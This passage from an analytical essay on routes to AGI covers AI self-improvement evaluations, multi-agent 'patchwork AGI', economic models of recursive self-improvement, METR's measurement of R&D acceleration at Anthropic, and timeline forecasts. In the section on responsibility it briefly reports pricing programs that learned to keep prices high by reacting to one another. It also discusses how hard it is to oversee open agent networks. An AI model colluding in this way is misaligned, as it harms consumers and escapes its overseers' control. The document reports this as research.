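| Internal Research Debugging | Initial | Find out why real OpenAI experiments failed, using their code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Initial | Make a calculation run faster on an OpenAI chip without changing its output |
| NanoGPT | Secondary | Reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
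| PostTrainBench Lite | Secondary | Improve a trained model at one task within a fixed budget |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Secondary | Train a model on competition data and make accurate predictions |

PostTrainBench Lite resembles a small version of RSI Arena, but with one known target instead of general usefulness. Mowshowitz calls Astra's result on NanoGPT "a huge jump". He thinks the five tests are too few to give a full picture, but good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience using the model.

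That combination is necessary because the tests do not measure what the 2025 threshold describes. A model could be excellent at speeding up calculations and still add little to a laboratory whose researchers spend most of their time deciding what to try. The tests also change, which makes it hard for outsiders to track a single score from year to year. OpenAI used four tests for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and only one of them, MLE-Bench, appears in the new set, in a revised form.

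The rating is still significant, partly because it is inconvenient for OpenAI, which could have placed Astra just below the High threshold to avoid attention. But High describes a very capable assistant, and most of Good's loop lies between that level and Critical.

### Does an AI researcher have to be general already?

An AI that was strong only in AI research might still produce a general system, because a designer does not need the skills of the system it designs. AlphaZero's programmers could not have beaten Stockfish at chess, but they knew how to set up the training through which AlphaZero learned to do so.

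Drexler extends this idea by equating general intelligence with a general ability to develop new capabilities. A laboratory whose research tools could quickly produce a good AI translator, and then a good AI tax adviser, would be able to meet almost any new demand, even if the tools themselves could neither translate nor give tax advice. By this standard, the development process as a whole would be general before any one model was.

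Training an AI to give good tax advice takes realistic cases and a way to score the advice, and both require some understanding of tax and of what clients need. A system without that understanding would improve mainly where a computer can check the answers. *MetaRSI / RSI2* argues that recursive self-improvement is limited mainly by the format in which results can be checked, rather than by the subject. It concludes that higher scores on scientific benchmarks show only a restricted ability, not general competence in the science.

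For example, in RSI Arena, the model with the best score on a mathematics competition came eighth out of ten in the human ratings. An agent guided only by the competition score could have kept raising its model's score for weeks without making the model a better assistant.

GPT-6.2 provides weak evidence that models with similar general ability can differ in their skill at AI research. Mowshowitz notes that Astra and Sol score very close to each other on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, although only Astra reached the High threshold for self-improvement. The evidence is weak because any threshold will sometimes separate two similar models, and because neither of these models is narrow.

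Every demonstration so far has also relied on general-purpose models. AlphaEvolve used Gemini, the Darwin Gödel Machine used Anthropic's Claude, and all ten agents in RSI Arena ran on such models. These models learned to program through the same kind of training that taught them to write letters and explain history. Nobody has built a strong AI researcher that has no knowledge of other fields, and a developer would have little reason to try, since ideas for AI research often come from those fields.

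More realistically, a system that already has broad but uneven abilities could use AI research to fill its own gaps. It could probably do this first in programming and mathematics. In other fields, it would need slow feedback from the world or human judges like the voters in RSI Arena. Self-improvement therefore looks more like a way to speed up the other routes to AGI than a separate route. An automated laboratory might make larger models cheaper to train, or find the component that LeCun thinks is missing, but it would still have to find a method that works.

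## The view that general ability will arise from many systems working together

The automated laboratory that Drexler describes is one version of the broader idea that a group of AI systems could be general even if none of its members is. A research institute can solve problems that none of its scientists could solve alone, because a chemist, a statistician and an engineer each have expertise the others lack. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call the AI equivalent "patchwork AGI", a network of agents with different skills and tools in which each task would go to the agent that does it best.

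The main argument for this view is economic. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and developers build specialized models to meet that demand. Shared technical standards already let agents from different companies exchange work.

Large groups of AI systems are also becoming affordable. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 million today would cost about $1,000 or less in five years. But the same trend makes a single powerful model cheaper to run, which weakens the case for specialists. Tomašev and colleagues reply only that specialists may still be slightly cheaper.

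### Services, markets and unplanned groups

In Drexler's version, which is planned, companies would offer AI services, each with a limited task such as translation or engineering design, and people would combine them to reach goals that people had set. As in the automated laboratory, some services would develop new ones, which would make the whole collection general. Agents that pursue goals could be among the products, but Drexler does not think progress depends on them.

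Goertzel's SingularityNET uses a market instead of a planner. He told The Millennium Project that an AI on the network that needs help can buy it from another, pay in cryptocurrency and rate the seller's competence. *An Overview of Blockchain Integration with Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives the example of a program that looks for profanity in the news and needs a translation service for stories in foreign languages.

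To arrange this without a person's help, a program has to know what each service accepts and returns, how long it takes and what it costs. *A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a language that SingularityNET was developing for this purpose. Goertzel also planned for the services to act as plug-ins for his Hyperon system, according to *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023).

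A market can also improve its members without anyone redesigning them. *Diagon* (2026) describes a test market in which AI agents post tasks, submit sealed bids and build up reputations. The software regularly removes the poorest agent and copies the richest. This process favours whatever earns money, which will be general ability only if buyers want many different things and can recognise good work.

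Glenn describes a "mixed" scenario in which a group of AGIs forms without anyone planning it. Governments, companies and criminals build separate AGIs, and others grow out of developers' sharing platforms. As these AGIs interact with one another, with connected devices and with people online, a superintelligence emerges without anyone being aware of it. These AIs are already general, so the scenario does little to explain how narrow AI could become AGI. Glenn also suggests that AGI might emerge from interactions on SingularityNET, but he does not say how.

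Tomašev and colleagues describe a more specific mechanism, in which agents could find one another through directories and borrow or buy the skills they lack. The network's ability might grow slowly, or jump when somebody introduces a better program for assigning tasks. The agents might also hire people for narrow jobs, such as physical work. Tomašev and colleagues would still count the result as a weaker form of patchwork AGI if the agents set the objectives.

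### One request, divided among agents

Tomašev and colleagues give an example in which several agents produce a report on a company's finances. Agent A splits up the work. Agent B searches for news and company filings, C extracts the figures from the filings, and D writes and runs code to find trends. A then combines the results.

Now suppose the company's revenue rose 12.5%, from $80 million last year to $90 million this year, but C copies a nine-month figure of $66 million as if it covered the whole year. D correctly calculates that $66 million is 17.5% less than $80 million, and A writes a clear, well-organised warning that the company is shrinking.

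A fifth agent could check the report before it goes out. If it reads only A's draft, it will probably find nothing wrong, because the text and the arithmetic agree. To catch the error, it has to trace the $66 million back to the filing and notice the dates. It then has to send the task back to C, and D and A have to redo their parts. Good checking therefore repeats some of the work the group divided up.

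The group works faster because B can look for news while C reads a filing. It can also hold more material, since no agent has to keep every document in its limited working memory. But A receives only what the others pass on, so if C's message leaves out the dates, A cannot detect the problem.

Several agents can also answer the same question and vote. Three agents that are each right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, will produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. If they are copies that fail on the same questions, the vote is right only 80% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in copies because they are less likely to have conflicting aims, but the similarity between copies also makes them poor at catching one another's mistakes.

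### When a group beats one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the most extensive comparison of single agents and groups in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, giving both the same tools and matched computing budgets. The main experiment used groups of up to four agents. In some groups the agents worked separately and a program simply joined their results. In others they debated, reported to a coordinator, or did both.

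| Task | One agent | Highest group score reported | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% |

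Averaged over every kind of group and task, the change was −0.3%, but the differences between tasks are much more informative. In financial research, one agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third considered the effects on the business. A single agent had to work through the same sources one at a time and covered fewer of them.

Minecraft crafting does not divide so well. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the blocks in place and crafted the wall. In a group with a coordinator, one agent handled the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. But looking up the recipe took a single step and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two jobs only added messages. Agents that worked separately did worst, scoring 70% below the single agent.

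Communication also becomes more expensive as a group grows. Kim and colleagues fitted this formula to the number of turns of reasoning that a group of n agents takes:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Because the exponent is greater than 1, doubling the size of the group more than doubles the number of turns. The formula predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, compared with a measured average of 7.2 for one agent. These predictions extend well beyond the groups used to fit the formula, and the number of turns varied widely between types of group.

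Kim and colleagues report that errors were amplified 17.2 times when agents worked separately and 4.4 times when a coordinator checked their work. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not how often groups failed. Groups failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

They also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time. This makes sense because a good agent leaves less for the others to correct. But the 45% threshold isn't firm. On office tasks, debating agents did better than a single agent, even though the single agent scored 62.9%. On command-line tasks, a single agent scored only 34.4%, yet using a coordinator lowered the score by 19.2%. The statistical evidence for the rule also weakened when the researchers allowed for having only six sets of tasks.

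### Adding more agents

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested groups of one to eight copies of the same model. Each copy received a different personality and area of expertise. The copies took turns commenting for three rounds, reading everything said so far. The first copy then wrote the answer.

With larger models, performance often rose and then fell as copies were added. In one test, a 72-billion-parameter model answered 61% of abstract algebra questions correctly with two copies, 73% with four and 65% with eight. The researchers added filler text to keep the total length constant, so longer conversations alone cannot explain the decline. But the samples were small. Each test used 17 questions asked three times, so the difference between two copies and four was only six correct answers out of 51.

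Mixing different models seems to help less than one might hope. In a small experiment by Kim and colleagues, groups that mixed strong and weak models under a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than groups made up only of the strong model. Mixed groups that debated did 2 points better, largely because of their stronger members. Agents can also go along with a group that is wrong. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shehata and Li in which agents did this after working out the correct answer themselves.

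Other research is more favourable to large groups. Qian and colleagues arranged agents in a network where each passed information only to certain others. Performance kept improving as the network grew to hundreds or thousands of agents, although the gains eventually levelled off. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites four other studies in which the benefits of adding agents levelled off or reversed. The best group size probably depends on both the task and how the agents share information.

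Both main experiments used models much weaker than those of late 2026. With better models, a group may have less advantage over a single model on the same tasks. But better models can also attempt longer projects, some of which should be easier to divide among several models.

### Whether the parts have to be general already

A more basic limitation of these experiments as evidence for this route to AGI is that every agent ran on a general-purpose language model, as in the demonstrations of self-improvement. The results show when cooperation improves systems that are already broad, but not that narrow systems can become general together.

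Li and colleagues provide some evidence against the stronger claim. Their smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, did not consistently benefit from working in groups, even though these models have much broader abilities than a chess program. If eight copies of a weak general-purpose model cannot make up for one another's weaknesses, there is little reason to expect eight narrow programs to do so, although narrow programs with different skills might complement one another.

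The profanity detector and the translator are narrow parts that achieve more together, but someone has to realise that a foreign story needs translating before the detector can check it. A programmer can write that rule in advance for two services, but when there are thousands of services and the request is unfamiliar, the coordinator has to understand the request, know what each service can do and judge whether the result makes sense. Those abilities are much of what people mean by general intelligence, so the group's generality may come mainly from its coordinator.

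One of Kim and colleagues' results complicates this objection. When they mixed strong and weak models in groups with a coordinator, the groups did better with the strong models as workers than as the coordinator. Coordination may therefore take less ability than the work itself. But the weak coordinators were still language models, with far more general knowledge than a simple program for assigning tasks.

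A market can spread the coordination among many buyers, each of which needs to understand only its own purchase. Human economies work this way, and no individual knows how to make everything that goes into a car, but each buyer is a person who already has general intelligence. The brain is a better example for supporters of this route, because no single neuron can think. Its simple parts produce general intelligence, but only after evolution and learning have shaped the connections between them, and putting narrow programs on a shared network does not supply that process.

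Tomašev and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by making a weaker claim. Their agents are below the level of AGI but need not be narrow, and they fill gaps in one another's abilities. This is plausible for today's systems, whose abilities are uneven. A good test would be whether a group can regularly solve problems in many fields that none of its members can solve alone. The groups that Kim and colleagues tested on financial tasks come closest, but finance is only one field, and a single agent already succeeded at about a third of the tasks.

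### Responsibility for the whole

Suppose a different company owns each of the five agents, and the investor loses money because of the false report. C's owner made the original mistake. A's owner sold the report, and the checker's owner approved it. D calculated correctly from the figure it received. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands", in which there may be no single agent fully responsible for the harm.

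They propose giving every agent an identity tied to its legal owner and keeping a tamper-proof record of its actions. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) suggests using blockchains (shared records that no single participant controls) for payments, evaluations and evidence in disputes. Such records could show that the $66 million came from C, but not how much blame belongs to the checker that missed it.

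Company law offers a partial answer, since a court can hold a firm liable without deciding which employee was at fault. Tomašev and colleagues think similar rules could work for groups of agents. Such rules would suit Drexler's services when one company sells the combined product. They would be much harder to apply to a group that formed for a single request and then broke up, because it may lack the directors and assets that a firm has.

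Testing has a similar problem, because each agent can pass its own safety tests and the group can still behave badly. For example, Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating, by reacting to one another. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a gap between checking individual agents and assuring the safety of the whole system. A developer can test a new model before releasing it, but an open network has no release date, and its members change constantly. One new coordinator could give the network abilities that nobody has tested.

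Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless think a group of agents could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can inspect their messages to each other more easily than the calculations inside one model. That is an advantage in a closed market whose operator records every message and can suspend any member, but agents on the open internet have no such operator. To stop a dangerous project there, someone would have to find every agent that had taken on part of it, including those hired by other agents.

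## Whether self-improvement speeds up or runs out

An automated laboratory can keep accelerating only if AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder. Economists have a simple model of the same problem in ordinary science, where researchers build on earlier discoveries but have already made the easy ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on METR's website, discusses a new paper on whether the feedback in AI research could be strong enough to sustain itself.

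### A model of the loop

Let A stand for the level of AI software, measured by how much a developer can get out of a fixed set of chips. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many equally capable AI researchers. The model assumes that software improves at this rate:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × R^c

R is research effort, which includes people, AI agents and the experiments they run. b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.4 and effort stays constant, software that has become 32 times better improves at only a quarter of its original percentage rate. c measures how much research speeds up when effort increases. If c is 0.6, doubling the effort makes research only about 50% faster, because researchers repeat or wait for one another's work.

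Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that R rises in proportion to A. The equation becomes:

dA/dt = k × A^(1+c−b)

The percentage growth rate is k × A^(c−b), where k is a constant. As software improves, this rate rises if c is greater than b and falls if c is smaller. Each doubling takes 2^(b−c) times as long as the one before. If c = 0.6 and b = 0.4, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last, and if the two values are swapped, each takes 15% longer.

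If the first doubling takes a year, the model gives these times:

| | c − b = 0.2 | c − b = 0 | c − b = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Third | 9.1 months | 12 months | 15.8 months |
| Tenth | 3.4 months | 12 months | 41.8 months |
| All ten, a thousandfold gain | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20.2 years |

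When c − b is 0.2, all later doublings would take two more years in total. The formula then gives infinitely good software, which is impossible. Genewein and colleagues call this pattern hyperbolic growth and expect frictions to bend the curve into an S shape long before it reaches infinity. Nobody knows when the frictions would start to matter.

Even if c is smaller than b and an intelligence explosion would not last, progress could be very fast for a year or two, because full automation could itself raise research effort enormously. Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, a non-profit, told Transformer for its article *When AI starts writing itself* that only "double digits" of top human researchers may be driving the biggest innovations today, whereas a company could run thousands or millions of copies of an equally good AI. If the extra effort cut the first doubling from a year to a month,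 the ten doublings would take about 20 months even with c − b at −0.2.

The model treats software as one quantity, though an AI may write code far better than it chooses experiments. It keeps b and c fixed, although there must be some limit to how efficient software can become. It leaves out new chips, the time a large training run takes, and any decision by a company or government to slow down. The second equation also assumes full automation, which no company has reached.

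### Estimating b and c

Researchers can't observe b or c directly, but they can get some evidence about their ratio from history. If effort and software have both grown steadily, the model implies that c/b equals the number of times software doubles for each doubling of effort. If the ratio is above 1, software progress speeds up once AI does all the research.

Genewein and colleagues report that the efficiency of AI algorithms has grown by a factor of three to six each year. The growth of research effort is much less certain, because companies added both staff and compute while also using outsiders' ideas. If efficiency tripled each year, c/b would be about 1.6 if effort doubled and about 0.8 if effort quadrupled. An error of a factor of two in estimating effort's annual growth is therefore enough to change the prediction from an explosion to a slowdown.

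Davidson and Tom Houlden allowed for this uncertainty in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They assumed that c/b would be between 0.4 and 3.6 when full automation begins and would fall as software neared its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These percentages depend on the ranges they chose, so they are better read as informed judgements than as measurements.

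The history of computer chips shows why rising research effort alone does not prove that progress will run out. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, so ideas had become harder to find. But over those four decades, density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only a little over four times, which makes c/b roughly 5. By this measure, chip research would have accelerated if better chips could have done the research.

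### Why the loop might stall

Daniel Eth and Davidson make the case for acceleration in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The self-improvement loop they describe avoids one of the slowest steps, building new chip factories, because better software gets more research out of existing chips. The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that good ideas become harder to find, that bottlenecks build up, and that large gains in computing have often produced much smaller gains in what machines can do. The history of chips weakens the first objection but not the other two.

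The most serious bottleneck is compute for experiments. If AI labour and experimental compute matter equally, and the amount of useful experimentation stays fixed while AI labour grows in proportion to A, then R grows only with the square root of A. With c = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the values that gave an explosion earlier, the difference that matters falls from 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, and each doubling takes 7% longer than the last.

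Supporters of Eth and Davidson's view can reply that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. This is true for small tests, but better software helps less when an idea works in a small model and fails in a large one. Researchers then have to test the idea near the scale of the next model, and that scale keeps growing.

OpenAI asked 101 people in its research division what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The question was hypothetical, but they seem to find compute scarcer than colleagues, since they would give up a smaller share of it.

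Tasks that people must still do impose a different kind of limit. If AI makes 90% of a project instant and people need as long as before for the remaining 10%, the project finishes ten times faster, and even better AI adds nothing until it takes over some of that 10%. Agents' reliability varies widely by task. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI succeed at 79% of the jobs that involve monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involve writing code for the systems that run finished models.

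Judgement may be the hardest of these tasks to hand over to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude matches skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its choice of goals. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

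Scarce data and slow physical tests are weaker objections to the self-improvement loop. They would delay general ability in fields such as medicine and business strategy, where reliable feedback is slow or scarce, but might not slow AI research.

Sceptics should be careful about which tasks they call distant. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, told Transformer in 2025 that AI was very far from doing even fairly simple software engineering on its own. That stopped being true about a year later. He also claimed that automating all of AI research would be vastly harder, which is still an open question.

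### What METR found at Anthropic

Four METR researchers examined Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

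An overall speed-up of 1.9 times implies a larger one in software. METR was confident that Anthropic had not started to increase its training compute at a faster rate. If growing compute had supplied half of the earlier progress and continued to add the same amount each year, software must have improved about 2.8 times as fast as before to account for the overall speed-up.

METR's claim that AI caused the change is less certain than the change itself. In the public report, METR supports the claim largely by ruling out faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative, and by citing interviews and staff surveys that were consistent with AI doubling the pace. It concluded that AI probably caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%" as quoted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), but that other causes had probably played a large part in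 late 2025. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, the AI-driven speed-up is about 1.7.

This is a reasonable guess, but there was no comparison group. If Anthropic's researchers had found a much better training method without AI's help in early 2026, the scores would have accelerated in the same way. Staff could probably have told METR about such a discovery, but they might also have overestimated how much AI had contributed to it.

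Anthropic's employees seem to have overestimated how much AI raises their productivity. Those using the company's strongest internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Some of these answers came from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and because it is generally hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. OpenAI's survey also makes a twelvefold gain look high, because anyone whose team had really become 12 times as productive should be willing to give up far more than 40% of it to keep the agents. However, the two companies' staff were using different models.

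Even so, a large gain in productivity can bring only a modest gain in progress. If labour makes up half of research effort and c is 0.6, multiplying labour by 12 multiplies the pace of progress by about 2.1.

The 1.9 depends on how METR calculated it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The 1.4 matters because Anthropic may have been catching up. METR lists an unusually slow start between 2023 and 2025 as one reason its estimate might be too high, and Zvi Mowshowitz raises the same possibility, since Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on Epoch's index. The index also consists of tasks with checkable answers, and Chan and Huamani of the Associated Press explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development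 amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define.

The 1.9 figure could also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further very recently, and the index has sometimes understated changes in real-world effects.

Outsiders cannot settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing what drives the speed-up would help others to go faster. That reason is plausible, but secrecy also suits Anthropic's commercial interests. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was contributing.

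Anthropic's published estimates had been lower. In September, the company claimed a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, but not a sustained doubling, in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He adds that data from unreleased models raised a later estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

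We can't tell from any of this whether c exceeds b. Whatever their values, progress should speed up while AI takes over more of the research, because total research effort is rising. Whether c exceeds b affects the pace of progress only after AI has taken over nearly all the research and further gains have to come from better software.

### Evidence from elsewhere

OpenAI's figures show much less acceleration. *Research acceleration* (November 2026) includes OpenAI's own version of Epoch AI's index, which rose at 16.4 points a year from August 2025. Epoch AI estimates a rise of 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024. Taken at face value, this is a speed-up of 17%, but the two indexes are not identical, so even that figure is rough. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that OpenAI released richer data than Anthropic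 and reached a more modest conclusion.

OpenAI's researchers used agents heavily during this time. The median researcher used about $2,400 worth of computation a day in October, and agents' estimated success on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If the gains in individual tasks are real, something else must be limiting overall progress. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report, from September, gave the likely explanation. It said that AI research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress would probably not keep pace with measures of activity.

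The writer Ramez Naam made a stronger criticism that month in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The later rise from 23% to 46% counts against that interpretation if the tasks stayed comparable, but the small change in OpenAI's index supports his wider point that agents can do a lot of work without speeding up progress.

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) concluded from this that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, assuming that each line was as useful and concise as before. Others at METR disagreed. The assumption is doubtful, because AI-written code may well be longer than it needs to be. Even if Kwa is right,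 the effect on overall progress could be small, since doubling labour raises the pace by only 23% when labour is half of research effort and c is 0.6.

Progress has also sped up before without much help from AI systems doing research. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four capability measures around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, built from coding tests that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed none. A new training method can evidently raise some scores sharply, but the rise may end when developers have used up the easy gains. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts this for reinforcement learning, with progress slowing in 2026 or 2027, once such training already takes a sizeable share of compute and companies can no longer increase it so cheaply.

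### Forecasts

METR's report changed several forecasts within days. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. Before the report, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

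Their methods give different dates. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives mid to late 2027, and extending workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only simulations in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, and a later date when they also require a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. A simple model by Davidson predicts superintelligence in around a year if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration.

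The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures. If Anthropic was partly catching up, many of the dates move later together. Before the report, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7 speed-up by November. The model may have been wrong, or the 1.7 may be too high. The forecasters considered several possible faults in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

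In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher is somewhat less likely than not to exist in 2027. At the slow end, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey conducted in April and May, before METR's assessment. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives another older forecast in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

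| Source | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027, but not far under | None stated |
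| OpenAI | AI researcher working under human supervision | March 2028 | A company target |
| Redwood Research | Powerful AI, in a sense close to Anthropic's | About 6% by early 2027; more likely than not within ten years | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | AGI arrives before 2100 |

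Definitions explain only part of the gap of more than 20 years. The institute's definition covers every occupation, and an AI could run a laboratory while still being worse at law or running a school than a good lawyer or headteacher. But Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. For AI to go from superhuman research to that level within months, the loop would have to speed up progress in fields far from AI research. The institute's median looks too late after the progress of 2026, and the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 depends heavily on one company's partly hidden data.

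### What would settle the dispute

The most direct test is to measure how long each doubling of software efficiency takes once AI does nearly all the research and the supply of chips stays the same. If efficiency triples every year, it doubles in about 7.6 months. The next doubling would take 6.6 months if c − b is 0.2 and 8.7 months if it is −0.2, a difference too small to detect reliably with today's measurements. The fourth doubling would take 5.0 months in the first case and 11.5 in the second. Getting that far takes around two years, and in the accelerating case much of the change would have happened before anyone could be sure that progress was accelerating.

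In the meantime, companies could learn more by giving some research teams extra agents, some extra compute, and some both, then comparing their progress after several months. If extra agents helped only the teams that also had more compute, compute would be a real bottleneck. Companies could also record who proposed each important idea and whether it worked, instead of relying on researchers' memories.

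Outsiders need a single index that covers every large company's models, including the unreleased ones, because a company's own chart looks the same whether it is catching up or accelerating. They also need results that don't come from benchmarks. Cunningham and Nate Rush made a start in August 2026 with *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, which examines public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. The algorithms matter most for this question because, if self-improvement speeds up, AI should keep finding better ones without extra chips.

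## How the route decides who can govern it, and what bad governance means

A government can supervise AGI development only if it can find the developers, and the number of developers depends on the route. An anonymous expert on existential risk, retired from the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), described the problem to The Millennium Project in 2023. If AGI requires a large increase in scale, governments need to deal with only a few very large AI companies, cloud providers and makers of graphics chips. If better algorithms, better data or new combinations of existing models are enough, many more people could build it, and governments would have to police them all.

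In the same study, Lambert Hogenhout of the UN Secretariat expected AI to be harder to govern than nuclear energy, which takes rare materials and specialised equipment. AI researchers share their methods openly, he said, and people can build systems "more or less unnoticeably". That is true of small models, but the largest ones need data centres that use as much electricity as a small city and are hard to hide.

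### How long scale keeps the number of developers small

The two cases are connected, because the scale needed for any given ability keeps falling. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms and cheaper hardware together cut the cost of training a model to a fixed level 4.5-fold a year. If the first AGI costs $10 billion to train, the same ability would cost about $1 billion a year and a half later. After about four and a half years it would cost $10 million, which thousands of organisations could afford. If algorithms improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, the cost would reach $10 million in just over three years.

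These figures may exaggerate how quickly small developers catch up. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of the measured gain in efficiency appears only in large training runs. If they are right, a university with a modest computer benefits much less than a company with a huge one.

Open-weight models also shorten the delay, because anyone who downloads a model avoids the cost of training it. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A year earlier, using different measures, it had estimated a lag of about a year. Benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open-weight models if their developers tune them to the tests. But even a year is short compared with the time governments usually take to write a law. A government also can't recall a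 model that thousands of people have copied, so it has to supervise the developer before publication.

Even after an AGI is published, a shortage of chips would limit what a small group could do with it. Someone with a few chips could run a few copies, while a large company could run millions. This limit loosens as models become cheaper to run.

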